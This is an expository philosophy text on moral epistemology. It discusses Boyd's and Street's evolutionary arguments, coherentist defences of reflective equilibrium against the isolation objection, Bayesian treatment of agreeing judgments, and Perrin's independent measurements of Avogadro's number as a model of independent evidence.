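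If Boyd is right, the verdict that the surgeon must not kill is more like an expert's forecast than an instrument reading. The relevant observations would include what happens to patients, and to people's willingness to go to hospital, where doctors do not respect such limits. When the verdict conflicts with a principle, its weight depends on the quality of the moral understanding behind it, not on how vividly it strikes us. Boyd's view would also help explain why people with different upbringings have different intuitions, since chemists trained in different theories would have different hunches too.

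The line between observation and trained judgment is not perfectly sharp. Boyd allows that some observations of other people involve trained judgment, as when someone sees that a friend is miserable behind a cheerful manner. But this judgment is about how someone is doing, and other evidence can confirm or correct it fairly directly, as when the friend bursts into tears or turns out to have been only tired. It is less clear what would confirm or correct the judgment that the surgeon must not kill.

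We find out how reliable a trained judgment is from its record. Suppose a chemist predicts success for 80 of every 100 reactions that later work, and for 20 of every 100 that later fail. Her prediction that a reaction will work has a likelihood ratio of 80/20, or 4. We can calculate this only because somebody ran the reactions. To calculate such a ratio for moral intuitions, we would need an independent way to find out which of them were correct. If goodness is what Boyd thinks it is, we could use observations of human well-being. But people who reject his theory of goodness, and any theory like it, will not accept those observations as a check.

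### Whether people started close enough to the truth

Since trained judgments inherit the faults of the theories behind them, Boyd needs a reason to think people's early moral beliefs were roughly true. On his theory, this depends on whether people, at least since the ancient Greeks, have understood human needs well enough to learn from new experience, including experience of new social arrangements such as democracy. He thinks this comes down to whether we can study human beings empirically, and that we plainly can.

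A critic might object that if morality consists of natural facts, most people have been profoundly wrong about it, since most have probably always believed that it comes from God. Boyd answers with an example from biology. Until Darwin, nearly all biologists believed that God had directly designed the useful features of plants and animals. They still learned an enormous amount about anatomy and behaviour, and Darwin's discovery depended on that knowledge. Similarly, someone who believes that God forbids neglecting the sick may know a great deal about what sick people need.

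We know that the corpuscular theory was close enough to the truth because we have seen the chemistry that came after it, but Lenman doubts that the history of ethics contains any comparable success. He imagines telling Plato and Aristotle about aeroplanes and modern medicine. They would be impressed, because even without modern physics they knew that flying is hard. But if they heard that slavery is now illegal almost everywhere and that democracy has spread, Aristotle, who approved of slavery, might shrug, and Plato, who deplored democracy, would be appalled. If slavery had spread instead, people would now look back on that as moral progress.

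A naturalist could reply that some successes would impress both men. Far fewer children die now than in ancient Athens, and one doesn't need modern moral beliefs to see that parents want their children to live. This shows that people have become better at meeting certain needs, but not that moral goodness consists in meeting everyone's needs, which Aristotle could deny while admiring the medicine. Lenman makes this point against naturalism in general. Scientists can tell us how to bring about goodness once we have settled what it is, but he thinks that observation can only inform the question of what goodness is, not settle it.

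Boyd also faces a charge of circularity, since he assumes a theory of goodness to explain how people could have learned about goodness. He replies that realists about any subject have to do this. For example, we use our best theory of atoms to explain how early chemists were in contact with atoms. We then compare the whole realist account with its opponents' best account. He adds that defenders of any plausible moral theory could argue in a similar way, and that their accounts would agree about many particular cases of moral knowledge and error. This agreement counts for less if all the theories grew out of the same moral tradition.

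Boyd's most direct argument that people started close to the truth appeals to evolution. He argues that it is no accident that evolution produced creatures who can recognize many of their own and one another's basic needs, so early beliefs about human goods depended much less on luck than the corpuscular theory did. Early thinkers tried to understand unfamiliar things by comparing them with kinds of order they already partly understood, such as mathematics, the mind and machines, and in chemistry the comparison with machines happened to work. Boyd concludes that moral knowledge is easier to explain than scientific knowledge.

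### Street's Darwinian dilemma

Street (2006), in *A Darwinian Dilemma for Realist Theories of Value*, draws nearly the opposite conclusion from evolution. She argues against the view that some facts about what is good, right or worth doing hold independently of all our evaluative attitudes (our desires, approvals and judgments of value). She names Boyd's article as one of the main statements of the naturalist version of this view.

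Street begins with the influence of natural selection on what people value. Nearly everywhere, people think they owe more to their own children than to strangers, and that they ought to repay kindness. Creatures with the opposite tendencies would have left few descendants. Street thinks selection acted on tendencies simpler than finished moral judgments, such as the pull a chimpanzee seems to feel towards helping another that has groomed it. These tendencies later influenced what people judged on reflection. If humans had evolved to be more like lions, men might often feel that they should kill other men's children, and our moral codes would probably be very different.

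Street argues that a realist has no acceptable account of how these influences relate to the independent moral truth. If there is no relation, we are like sailors who set out for Bermuda and let the wind and tides steer the boat, and we would need extraordinary luck to reach the truth. Street says reflection cannot solve this problem, because people who use reflective equilibrium test some of their evaluative judgments against others. If evolution has distorted most of them, people are using distorted judgments to correct distorted judgments. McKay (2023), in *Can Rational Reflection Save Moral Knowledge from Debunking?*, also denies that moral reflection is independent enough of evolution to rescue moral knowledge.

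The realist can say instead that our ancestors evolved to recognize moral truths because recognizing them was useful. Street calls this the tracking account, and thinks the adaptive link account is a better explanation. A parent who judges that she ought to feed her child will usually do so, which makes the child more likely to survive. The judgment helps by linking a situation to a useful response, much as a reflex pulls a hand away from a hot surface, and it would help just as much if it were false. This explanation is simpler because it doesn't mention moral truth. It also covers tendencies that many people now reject, such as favouring one's own group over outsiders. The tracking account cannot explain these tendencies by saying that they are correct.

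Street argues that evolution would have led people to believe they have special duties to their children whether or not they have them, which would make the likelihood ratio 1.

She does not think the argument also undermines science. It helped our ancestors to believe there was a fire in front of them when there was one, because real fires burn people. We have to mention fires to explain why such beliefs were useful. Scientists also use reflective equilibrium, but they need not suppose that most of their starting beliefs were off track. This is a more promising version of the contrast Harman looked for between the cat case and the proton case. *Evolutionary Debunking of Moral Realism* (2014) requires evolutionary debunking arguments, which try to discredit moral beliefs by explaining where they came from, to be selective in this way. Otherwise, they would be hard to distinguish from more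 general kinds of scepticism.

### The naturalist reply

A naturalist like Boyd can accept most of the evolutionary story. If goodness consists partly of people having enough to eat, then facts about goodness include facts about hunger, and it is as easy to see why our ancestors needed to recognize hunger as why they needed to recognize fire. Sterelny and Fraser defend the related view that moral facts are facts about cooperation and the conditions that support or undermine it. True beliefs about these things help people get along and so succeed. Sterelny and Fraser regard this as only a partial vindication of morality, because moral thinking has several evolutionary sources and not all of them favoured true beliefs.

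Other realists question whether the adaptive link account is better. Artiga (2015), in *Rescuing Tracking Theories of Morality*, argues that the three main objections to tracking all fail. *Scientific Unity in Street's Darwinian Dilemma* answers the objection that tracking is less simple by arguing that a realist can use it to explain both moral attitudes and attitudes about what to believe, whereas some anti-realists need a separate explanation for each.

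Street anticipates the naturalist reply. She grants that our ancestors could have evolved to recognize many kinds of natural facts, but asks how we know which of those facts are the moral ones. Naturalists answer partly by relying on their moral judgments, which evolution also influenced. She finds it even harder to see how knowing that goodness is identical with a particular set of natural facts could have helped anyone survive. *Darwinian Normative Skepticism* also raises problems for the naturalist reply.

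This is a serious difficulty for Boyd, because his cluster includes the needs of people in general. Evolution may well explain why a mother notices and cares that her child is hungry. It does not so easily explain why she would be right to think that a stranger's hunger also matters, and it may explain why so many people have thought it doesn't.

Boyd can answer with his theory of reference, according to which the word "good" refers to whatever regulates its use in the right way. If human needs have regulated its use in this way, the word came to refer to them because they influenced how people used it. There is then no lucky coincidence to explain, and people did not require a special ability to detect that goodness is the satisfaction of human needs.

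Street considers views of roughly this kind and denies that they are fully realist. Suppose that in another community, the success of dominant males regulated the use of the word "good". If reference works as Boyd thinks, members of this community who called a man "good" for killing his rival's children would be talking about something other than goodness, so they would not be wrong about goodness. Street counts a view as realist only if one of the two communities could be mistaken by a standard that depends on neither community's attitudes. *Evolutionary Debunking, Realism and Anthropocentric Metasemantics* argues that this line of thought confuses how a word comes to refer to a thing with whether the thing depends on our minds. For example, people's habits of speech made "water" the name of water, but water would exist without those habits.

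That distinction protects realism as Boyd defines it. Whether a famine policy meets people's needs does not depend on whether anyone approves of it, so people can have true and false beliefs about its goodness, and can learn from experience which are true. But Boyd cannot say that the other community has overlooked a moral fact that it was trying to describe. Many people hope that moral realism will let them say this, and they will find his version unacceptable.

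Evolution is also only one cause of moral belief. The philosopher Hopster argues that realists who reject the evolutionary premise may still face a challenge from historical explanations of what people came to believe, and Street herself says that her dilemma is not distinctly Darwinian. A naturalist therefore has to show that human needs influenced both our ancestors' instincts and later moral teaching. This looks easy for some beliefs, such as the belief that parents should feed their children. It is harder for the divine right of kings, because we can explain why people believed in it almost entirely by how it benefited kings. A king's subject who immediately felt that rebellion was wicked was also making a trained judgment.

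## A coherent belief in random killing and the isolation objection

That subject at least shared his belief with most of his neighbours. In *Is Reflective Equilibrium Enough?* (2010), Thomas Kelly and Sarah McGrath imagine someone with a much stranger belief, the considered judgment that people are morally required to kill at random from time to time. He follows the method of reflective equilibrium without error and still believes this at the end.

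Suppose he is calm when he makes the judgment, knows the relevant facts, feels no hesitation and has nothing to gain from anyone's death. The judgment then passes Rawls's filter. When he looks for principles, he finds that a general ban on killing conflicts with this judgment, so he adopts a ban with an exception for occasional random killings. He may also come to believe that people who live in perfect safety never learn to value their lives. If a philosopher describes a new case, his immediate reaction agrees with his principles.

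Kelly and McGrath think it would be unreasonable for him to believe this, however well it fits his other views. One remedy is to let people start only from judgments they are already justified in holding. But then reflective equilibrium doesn't explain where moral justification comes from, because some justification must exist before the method begins.

If a moral theory only describes a person's sense of justice, as Rawls's comparison with grammar suggests, an accurate theory of this man's sense of justice would include the duty to kill. Realists think he is wrong about something that does not depend on his sense of justice. They have to explain why coherence should count as evidence of truth in other people's moral beliefs if it counts for so little in his.

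### Brink's coherentism

Brink gives the most detailed answer of any naturalist. Yasenchuk (1995), in *A Critique of Assimilative Moral Realism*, describes him as a moral realist who puts moral inquiry on a par with science. Brink is also a coherentist, so he thinks moral beliefs are justified only by other beliefs.

In *A Coherentist Moral Epistemology*, the fifth chapter of *Moral Realism and the Foundations of Ethics* (1989), Brink observes that moral realists from Samuel Clarke in the early eighteenth century to W. D. Ross in the twentieth seem to have assumed that a realist must be a foundationalist. They became intuitionists, who hold that people know some moral truths without inferring them from anything else. Many later philosophers kept the assumption but found intuitionism mysterious, so they rejected moral realism. Brink thinks the problem is foundationalism itself, and that intuitionism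 is as plausible as foundationalism about any other subject.

Brink's main argument against foundationalism is that people are justified in a belief only if they have some reason to think it is true. For example, a woman's reason for thinking that her belief that a law is just is true might be that she understands what the law does and has nothing to gain from it, and that beliefs formed in this way are usually right. These are second-order beliefs, or beliefs about beliefs. If justification always requires them, no belief can justify itself, not even the belief that burning a cat is wrong.

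This requirement may be too strong. Sayre-McCord, a fellow coherentist, rejects it in *Coherentist Epistemology and Moral Theory* (1996). He argues that people can respond properly to their evidence without having beliefs about their own beliefs. He also points out that if every belief needs a second-order belief to support it, the second-order belief will need a third-order one, and so on without end.

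Brink's account of considered moral beliefs is somewhat more demanding than Rawls's. The person holding the belief must know the relevant non-moral facts, reason well, be impartial, and also have tried to imagine how things look to everyone affected. The last condition makes sense if morality is about human good and harm, because someone who has imagined other people's interests fairly and vividly is more likely to be right about what harms them.

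Considered beliefs play some of the role in ethics that observations play in science. Brink thinks we can also test a moral theory by adding auxiliary hypotheses to a moral principle until it implies something we can observe, as Sturgeon did with the claim that Hitler was decent. Yasenchuk argues, on technical grounds, that we cannot test moral principles this way.

In *Moral realism and the sceptical arguments from disagreement and queerness*, Brink (1984) had earlier used coherentism to answer J. L. Mackie, who argued that objective moral facts would be so strange that people would need a special faculty to detect them. Brink replied that a coherentist does not need such a faculty. According to Pomona College's course notes, *Ethical Theory Spring 2019* (2019), his answer is that we study human flourishing with the ordinary tools of the social sciences. Brink added that coherentist reasoning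 can in principle resolve genuine moral disputes. A dispute with the random killer would severely test that claim.

Brink again relies on second-order beliefs to explain why coherence is evidence of truth. A person's moral beliefs have to fit with one another and with her beliefs about what people are like, how they come to hold moral beliefs, and when they tend to get things right. If they do, she has an explanation of how she could have learned what is right. If that explanation is true, her moral beliefs are probably close to the truth.

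The random killer would find this hard. He can claim to be impartial, since he chooses his victims by lot, but he also has to imagine their terror and their families' grief, and still judge that he must kill them. Then he has to explain how he discovered a duty that almost nobody else has noticed. If he accepts ordinary psychology, he will probably conclude that something is wrong with him. But he may believe that a few people in each generation are born able to detect duties that others miss. This belief can be consistent with the rest of his beliefs even though it conflicts with what we know about psychology.

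### Beliefs that have lost touch with the facts

Coherentists face the same problem outside ethics. In 1934 the philosopher Moritz Schlick objected that if coherence were the test of truth, we would have to accept a well-made fairy tale as readily as a history book. Brink can agree that the fairy tale is false, because he does not define truth as coherence. But he still has to explain what is wrong with believing it when it fits perfectly with a person's other beliefs.

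The isolation objection is that a set of beliefs can be fully coherent and yet have no contact with the facts. Sayre-McCord discusses a woman whose beliefs are fully coherent until a neural accident fixes them in place, so that experience no longer changes them. If she was enjoying the sunshine at the time, she will still believe that the sun is out when she is standing in a thunderstorm. Her beliefs are as coherent as before, but it seems absurd to say that they are as well justified.

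In ethics, critics usually direct the objection at the judgments people start with. Brandt argued in *A Theory of the Good and the Right* (1979) that coherence makes beliefs more credible only if some of them are already credible independently of coherence. Observations might meet this condition. Brandt thought that if moral judgments do not, people who use reflective equilibrium are only rearranging their prejudices. Cloos (2009) calls this the input objection in *The Evidential Weight of Considered Moral Judgments*.

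R. M. Hare made a similar complaint about Rawls's method, which he considered "rigged". As Stainer (2018) explains the complaint in *Coherentism in Moral Epistemology*, the principles and background theories are supposed to correct bad judgments, but people choose them partly because they agree with those same judgments. In *Sidgwick and Reflective Equilibrium* (1974), Peter Singer suggested that many of these judgments were probably left over from abandoned religions, from warped views of sex and the body, or from customs that once helped groups survive in conditions that have long disappeared. If he is right, some of our judgments may be worse than no evidence, because people would be more likely to make them when they are false.

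These critics need an alternative, and Singer preferred to start from self-evident moral axioms, as the nineteenth-century utilitarian Henry Sidgwick had done. Knight's *The Method of Reflective Equilibrium* defends the method by arguing that nobody can derive moral principles from morally neutral facts, so we have little choice but to rely on human judgments of some kind. This is a good answer to Singer, since finding an axiom self-evident is also a human judgment. But having little choice but to rely on human judgments does not show that any of them are credible.

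Some people would blame Rawls's filter for admitting the killer's judgment. Rechnitzer and Schmidt (2022), in *Reflective Equilibrium Is Enough*, argue that the method does not need a filter. Their proposal avoids the awkward question of which judgments to admit, but it leaves only the search for equilibrium to expose the killer's mistake, which it fails to do in his case.

### BonJour's requirement of spontaneous beliefs

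According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Coherentism in Epistemology*, coherentism is a minority view among epistemologists, and moral epistemology is probably the only field where it is widely accepted. Laurence BonJour was one of the few to defend it for empirical knowledge in general. In *The Structure of Empirical Knowledge* (1985), he tried to answer the isolation objection by requiring a coherent system of beliefs to receive input from outside the system.

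People often form beliefs that they neither infer nor choose, which BonJour calls cognitively spontaneous. For instance, someone looks up and at once believes that there is a red book on the desk. BonJour argued that a system of beliefs can amount to knowledge of the world only if it treats a reasonable variety of spontaneous beliefs as reliable. A fairy tale does not meet this requirement, and the woman with the frozen beliefs will not meet it for long, because she forms no new beliefs.

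Spontaneous beliefs are useful because they can conflict with what a person expects. She might expect an empty desk but see a book on it. If her beliefs stay coherent for years while she keeps forming new spontaneous ones, that coherence needs an explanation. BonJour thought the best explanation was that her beliefs roughly correspond to an independent world.

Moral intuitions are spontaneous too, and they can be just as unwelcome. A utilitarian who hears about the surgeon may feel at once that the killing would be wrong and wish that she didn't. But the random killer also has spontaneous moral beliefs. He might wake up one morning certain that the day has come. He regards these convictions as reliable, they recur, and they fit everything else he believes, so his moral beliefs seem to meet BonJour's requirement. But they lack BonJour's explanation, because we can explain all his convictions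 by a peculiarity of his mind, without supposing that there is a duty to kill. Harman makes the same argument about the burning cat, but in the killer's case nearly everyone will accept it.

BonJour meant his requirement to be consistent with coherentism, since a person's other beliefs determine which spontaneous beliefs she should trust. But the requirement helps with isolation only if some spontaneous beliefs respond to the facts, and coherence cannot make them do so. If they do respond to the facts, they have some credibility of their own, as modest foundationalists believe. BonJour later gave up coherentism for foundationalism.

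Cloos reaches a similar position in ethics. He thinks we can answer the input objection by reinterpreting reflective equilibrium using recent work on intuitionism. This keeps the method but abandons the coherentist account of why it works.

### Daniels and the request for more time

Daniels answered the complaint about credibility in *Wide Reflective Equilibrium and Theory Acceptance in Ethics* (1979). He accepted that we have better reason to trust observations than moral judgments. We can explain how light, eyes and training lead someone to report that a leaf is green, and why such reports are usually correct. But people worked out this explanation long after they began making observations, using theories they had tested by observation.

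Daniels argued that we should not expect a similar explanation for moral judgments before we have a good moral theory, because we do not yet know what kind of fact they report, or whether they report facts at all. Once people have reached wide reflective equilibrium, they might be able to say which considered judgments were reliable and why. He also doubted that "the leaf is green" was the right comparison. The judgment that it is wrong to hurt people for no reason is more like a theoretical claim, and someone who doubts it will want reasons for it rather than an explanation of what caused the judgment.

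This answer keeps coherentism, but it relies on a future explanation of why moral judgments are reliable. That may be reasonable, since the lack of an explanation so far does not show that moral judgments are worthless. But people had evidence that their eyes worked long before anyone understood vision, because they could reach for an apple they saw and find it in their hand. It is not clear what would give us similar evidence about moral judgments, and the random killer could appeal to a future explanation too.

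Daniels's independence constraint, which requires background theories to have some support of their own, was partly a response to Hare. Stainer thinks the constraint does not go far enough, because the background theories have moral assumptions built into them. He would give non-moral beliefs a much larger role in reflective equilibrium, but he treats neither these beliefs nor moral intuitions as a foundation. His version is still coherentist and resembles Brink's.

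It would at least make the killer's position less comfortable, because he would have to take account of what random killings do to the victims' children and to a town where nobody feels safe. But he could accept all these facts and still think his duty more important. Like the cat's screams, they are evidence only to someone with a moral belief about how much such suffering matters, and he may not hold that belief strongly enough.

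### Sayre-McCord's defence

Sayre-McCord defends coherentism by claiming less for it than Brink does. He argues that a belief is justified to the extent that it coheres with a person's other beliefs, but he denies that coherence is a reason to think a set of beliefs is true.

He explains this by comparing it to expected utility theory, according to which a rational person chooses the option whose possible results have the highest average value to her, weighted by their probability. Suppose she takes an umbrella because it will probably rain and she hates getting wet. If taking the umbrella maximizes her expected utility, that only reflects the strength of these two reasons and is not a third one. Similarly, a person's evidence for a belief consists of her other beliefs, and coherence measures how strongly they support it.

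Sayre-McCord still has to say where the chain of support ends. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Coherentist Theories of Epistemic Justification* notes that philosophers long assumed that only foundationalists could solve this problem without giving in to scepticism. To solve it, Sayre-McCord distinguishes two kinds of justification. A belief is permissively justified if the person's other beliefs do not, on balance, count against it, and positively justified if they count in its favour. He argues that a permissively justified belief can give positive support to others, so the chain can end with such a belief.

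For example, someone who turns her head and suddenly believes there is a dog at her feet is positively justified, because she knows beliefs of this kind have usually been right. Someone who feels sure, yet again, that he will win the lottery is not justified at all, because he has plenty of reason to distrust the feeling. A belief with nothing for or against it is only permissively justified, and probably not for long, because as the person learns more, she will usually find reasons either to trust it or to give it up.

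This remains a form of coherentism, because a belief's relations to other beliefs determine whether it can end a chain of reasons. But one may doubt that a belief with no support of its own can support anything else. Sayre-McCord replies that this doubt comes mostly from thinking about wild hunches and superstitions, which people usually have reason to reject.

He can also explain part of what is wrong with the woman whose beliefs no longer change. If her experiences still give her evidence and she ignores it, she is unjustified, because she does not base her beliefs on her evidence. But if the accident prevents her experiences from giving her any new evidence, she may be justified, though her situation is sad. He sees no point in blaming her for failing to respond to evidence she does not have.

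He takes the same view of repugnant moral beliefs. He suspects that most people who hold them ignore a great deal of evidence against them out of prejudice, fear or self-interest, and such people are not justified. But in principle someone could grow up in surroundings so distorted that the available evidence supported a repugnant belief. That person would be justified in holding it, though morally worse for doing so. By this standard, Kelly and McGrath's killer could be justified too.

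Sayre-McCord thinks this gives the rest of us no reason to agree with such a person. He imagines a utilitarian whose moral views are more coherent than his own. If he believes that deliberate murder is always wrong and that a sadist's pleasure is worth nothing, he has evidence against utilitarianism, and he may reject it even if he has no neat principle to replace it. We can reject the killer's view for the same kind of reason. The killer may also change his mind. Scientists often dismiss the first few anomalies for a good theory, but they may become justified in trusting the anomalies and giving up the theory as more appear. Likewise, the killer might dismiss his horror at one death as weakness, but find this harder after several.

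Kelly and McGrath's verdict that the killer is unreasonable still seems right in one sense, because the killer is badly placed to find out the moral truth. A juror who convicts an innocent woman because of a brilliant forgery is in a similar position, though the juror has done nothing foolish. Sayre-McCord's theory covers whether people have made good use of what they have to go on, but a realist also wants to know whether what they have to go on is connected to the moral facts.

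Sayre-McCord addresses this question. He thinks that people who reflect on their beliefs have good reason to worry if the truth of those beliefs plays no part in explaining why they hold them. He is even inclined to say that we would not be justified in accepting some moral principles unless we thought their truth helped explain why we accept them. But this requires only that we believe in such a connection, and the killer believes in one too. Sayre-McCord thus preserves coherentism as a theory of justification but gives up Brink's claim that coherence is evidence of objective truth.

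### How much agreement can add

BonJour had hoped to keep that claim without assuming that any belief is credible to begin with. He compared spontaneous beliefs to witnesses who know nothing of one another's stories. He thought that if the witnesses agreed closely enough, we would have to believe them even if none deserved any trust alone, because only the truth of their stories would explain their agreement.

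To test this idea, suppose a thief has hidden a necklace in one of 100 lockers, and three witnesses each name locker 37. If all three are guessing, the chance that they all name 37 is one in a million, whether or not the necklace is there. The likelihood ratio is therefore 1, and the chance that the necklace is in locker 37 is still 1 in 100.

Now suppose each witness has a 10% chance of having seen the thief, and otherwise guesses at random. If the necklace is in locker 37, the chance that a given witness names that locker is 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.01, or 10.9%. If the necklace is somewhere else, the chance is 0.9 × 0.01, or 0.9%. The likelihood ratio for each witness is therefore about 12. One report raises the chance that the necklace is there from 1% to about 11%, and three matching reports raise it to about 95%. None of the witnesses is very trustworthy alone, and their agreement raises the probability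 only because each of them has a small chance of having seen the thief.

Luc Bovens and Stephan Hartmann, in *Bayesian Epistemology* (2003), and Erik Olsson, in *Against Coherence* (2005), studied such cases in general. One result is that coherence increases credibility only if the individual reports already have some. If independent reports each have a likelihood ratio of 1, the claim they support is no more probable after any number of them than before. Reports are independent in this sense if, once we know whether the claim is true, learning what one witness said doesn't help us predict what another will say. Bovens, Hartmann and Olsson also showed that no general measure of coherence guarantees that the more coherent of two sets of beliefs is more likely to be true, even when other things are equal.

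When independent reports all have the same ratio, the formula for updating odds becomes:

odds after the reports = odds before the reports × (likelihood ratio)^(number of reports)

Suppose we start at odds of 1 to 1 that some act is wrong, and five people independently judge that it is. If each judgment has a ratio of 1, the odds stay at 1 to 1, a probability of 50%. If each has a ratio of 1.5, the odds become 1.5⁵ to 1, or about 7.6 to 1, a probability of about 88%. The table also includes a ratio of 0.8, for judgments that people are slightly more likely to make when the judgments are false.

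| Agreeing judgments | Ratio of 0.8 each | Ratio of 1 each | Ratio of 1.5 each |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 44% | 50% | 60% |
| 2 | 39% | 50% | 69% |
| 5 | 25% | 50% | 88% |
| 10 | 10% | 50% | 98% |

Brandt was therefore right that reflective equilibrium cannot make up for starting judgments with no credibility. If Singer is right about where some of our judgments come from, agreement among them might even count against what they support. But the result helps naturalists too, because the starting judgments need only a little credibility. A judgment with a ratio of 1.5 is poor evidence by itself, but critics cannot dismiss a large body of such judgments just by showing that each one is weak.

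Brink needs the ratio to actually be above 1, not just for his second-order beliefs to imply that it is. The random killer's second-order beliefs also imply that his judgments are excellent evidence. If Brink's second-order beliefs are better, this must be because they are true, and their truth depends on how people actually came by their moral beliefs. Boyd's account of how human needs influenced moral language would give a naturalist the causal explanation needed here, but the truth of that account does not consist in its fit with anyone's beliefs. A realist who relies on it can still use reflective equilibrium to decide what to believe, but can no longer say that coherence alone explains why the method leads towards the truth.

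The table also assumes that the judgments are independent, and the killer's are not. If he feels certain on five different mornings that he must kill someone, the fifth judgment adds almost no support beyond the first. An ordinary person's judgments also support one another less than the table suggests, because they come from a single upbringing.

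## Perrin's measurements of atoms and the independence of evidence

Scientists who study things too small to see have a similar difficulty. Their measurements all depend on theory, so many matching results might come from one shared mistake. In the years after 1908, the French physicist Jean Perrin largely overcame this by measuring one quantity in several ways that had little in common.

In his Nobel lecture, *Discontinuous Structure of Matter*, Perrin (1926) explained why the success of chemistry had not settled whether atoms exist. Chemists knew how much heavier one kind of atom was than another, but the laws of chemistry would be the same if every atom were a thousand times smaller. To find the actual weights, someone had to measure Avogadro's number, the number of molecules in 2 grams of hydrogen or 32 grams of oxygen.

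Physicists had already estimated Avogadro's number, the number of molecules in a mole, from the behaviour of gases. They calculated the speed of the molecules from the pressure of a gas, and the distance a molecule travels between collisions from the gas's viscosity, or resistance to flow. Smaller molecules travel further before they collide, so physicists could combine this distance with the volume of the same substance when solid to work out the size and number of the molecules. Their results ranged from 40 × 10²² to 120 × 10²². Perrin admired this reasoning but thought it could not convince doubters, because it relied on simplifying assumptions, such as that molecules are spheres. He thought doubters would be convinced if "entirely different paths" led to the same values.

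### Counting grains in water

The constant, irregular jiggling of microscopic grains in water is called Brownian motion. Perrin reasoned that if molecules were knocking the grains about, each grain should behave like one enormous molecule. Air gets thinner with height, so a cloud of grains in water should too, but far more quickly because each grain is much heavier than an air molecule.

He prepared grains of nearly equal size from gamboge, a yellow resin, and counted about 13,000 of them at different heights, looking through a pinhole. The number of grains fell by about half for every 0.03 millimetres. In air, one would have to climb more than five kilometres for the same effect. If the grains behave like molecules, then:

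N = R × T × ln(n₁/n₂) / (w × h)

N is Avogadro's number, n₁ and n₂ are the counts at the lower and upper heights, and h is the distance between them. The weight w is the weight of a grain minus the weight of the water it displaces, T is the absolute temperature, and R is a constant known from ordinary gases. At 20°C, R × T is about 2,436 joules. For each grain, w was about 8.1 × 10⁻¹⁷ newtons, and the natural logarithm of 2 is 0.693. N is therefore 2,436 × 0.693 / (8.1 × 10⁻¹⁷ × 3 × 10⁻⁵), or about 69 × 10²². Perrin's exact counts gave 70.5 × 10²².

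The formula is very sensitive to the size of the grains, so Perrin measured their radius in two ways. He counted the grains in a known quantity of resin, which gave 0.212 thousandths of a millimetre. He also calculated the radius from the speed at which the grains sank, which gave 0.213. He repeated the experiment with other grains, some of them 40 times as heavy as others, and the value of N stayed roughly the same.

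Einstein's theory of Brownian motion provided two more methods, one based on how far a grain wanders in a given time and the other on how far it turns. According to the Nobel Prize's *Award ceremony speech* (1926), Perrin's three methods gave 68.2, 68.8 and 65 × 10²². Perrin also collected results from other fields. Radium, for example, emits particles that each become an atom of helium. Physicists could count these particles and measure how much helium a sample of radium produced, then calculate how many atoms a given amount of helium contains.

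| Measurement | Main assumption | Avogadro's number (× 10²²) |
|---|---|---|
| Viscosity of gases | Molecules are hard spheres | 40 to 120 |
| Thinning of grains with height | A grain has the same average energy as a molecule | 68.2 |
| Distance a grain wanders | The same, plus a law for the drag of water on a sphere | 68.8 |
| Turning of a grain | A grain has as much energy for turning as for moving | 65 |
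| Helium from radium | Each particle becomes one helium atom | 64 |
| Radiation from hot bodies | Hot bodies emit energy in fixed units | 64 |

### Why the agreement mattered

A mistake about the drag of water could spoil the measurement of wandering grains, but it would not affect the amount of helium that radium produces. If there were no molecules, the two methods could give nearly the same number of them only by a remarkable coincidence. Perrin pointed out that the grains could have led to almost any number. If they had spread evenly through the water, the formula would have given zero, and if they had all sunk to the bottom, it would have given infinity.

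Suppose the Brownian result had a 90% chance of falling within the range of the gas estimates if molecules exist, and a 2% chance if they do not. The likelihood ratio of the match is 90/2, or 45. If the radium result has the same ratio and is independent, the two together have a ratio of 45 × 45, or 2,025. The factor of 45 should not be counted once for each of Perrin's three Brownian results, because they share an assumption about the energy of the grains. All three were also 8% to 14% above the modern value of 60.2 × 10²², and an error in the size of the grains could have raised all of them.

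The philosopher Bas van Fraassen objects that each of these calculations assumes that molecules exist. In his view, Perrin showed how to measure a quantity in the theory, not that the theory is true. But this assumption did not guarantee that the results would agree. If light and heavy grains had given very different values, or radium had given a value a thousand times too large, the results would have counted strongly against the theory.

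The philosophers of science Ian Hacking, Peter Kosso and Philip Kitcher drew a general principle from cases like this. Observation may depend on theory, but the theory that scientists use to make an observation should be independent of the theory they are testing. Hacking's example was a small dense body in blood platelets that shows up under both an electron microscope and a fluorescence microscope. These instruments use different physical processes, so it would be very strange if both produced the same false image. Kitcher applied the principle to auxiliary hypotheses. Scientists always test hypotheses in bundles, but they can test the same hypothesis in different bundles. Perrin did this when he checked the size of his grains by counting them, a method that relied on neither the law of drag nor the theory that molecules make grains move.

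### Whether theory changes what people see

Independent evidence would be hard to get if scientists' theories changed what they saw. In the 1980s, the philosophers Jerry Fodor and Paul Churchland disagreed about how far this happens. Fodor relied on visual illusions. In the best known, one of two equally long lines looks longer because of the arrowheads at its ends, even to someone who has just measured both. Fodor concluded that perception is largely unaffected by what people believe, so scientists with opposing theories can still see the same thing.

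Churchland replied that perception changes with training. People who wear lenses that turn the world upside down gradually learn to get around in them, and a trained musician hears structure in a chord that other people miss. He added that if everyone's eyes and brains share the same built-in assumptions, observers will agree but may all be wrong. Fodor answered that getting used to lenses through long practice is not the same as seeing things differently because one has accepted a theory.

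Fodor seems right that accepting a new theory rarely changes what someone sees straight away, and Churchland seems right that years of practice can change it. Neither point undermines Perrin's counts, because someone who denied that atoms exist would have counted the same dots. Moral intuitions are less secure, because years of upbringing may shape them. A utilitarian who still feels that a surgeon must not kill one patient to save five is like someone who has measured the lines in the Müller-Lyer illusion and still sees one as longer. The illusion shows that such a persistent impression can be false.

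### Testing moral principles by observation

Sturgeon and Brink think people can test moral principles as they test scientific laws, by adding auxiliary hypotheses. Yasenchuk compares this with the law of gravity, which by itself is compatible with almost any path Venus might take. The law predicts a particular orbit only if astronomers add the hypothesis that no other forces act on Venus and the sun. They can check this hypothesis without assuming the law, for example by searching for other nearby bodies with telescopes.

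One of Sturgeon's examples has this form:

1. An act is wrong if and only if the agent could have done something else that would have produced a greater balance of pleasure over pain.
2. It is always wrong to kill a human being deliberately.
3. Therefore, whenever someone deliberately kills a human being, they could have done something else that would have produced a greater balance of pleasure over pain.

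The conclusion contains no moral terms, and historians and psychologists could look for evidence about it. Suppose they found that a guard who killed a tyrant prevented a massacre, and that nothing else he could have done would have prevented so much suffering. The conclusion would then be false, so at least one premise would have to be false too.

In a later article, which Lenman summarizes, Zangwill accepts that moral claims pass this test but objects that all sorts of garbage pass it too. An example from the philosopher Jobe shows how easily this happens. Suppose that if a person is happy on a Sunday, the Absolute is smiling on him, and that if the Absolute smiles on a person one day, he will be happy the next. It follows that anyone who is happy on Sunday will be happy on Monday. We can check this, but we will learn nothing about the Absolute from the result.

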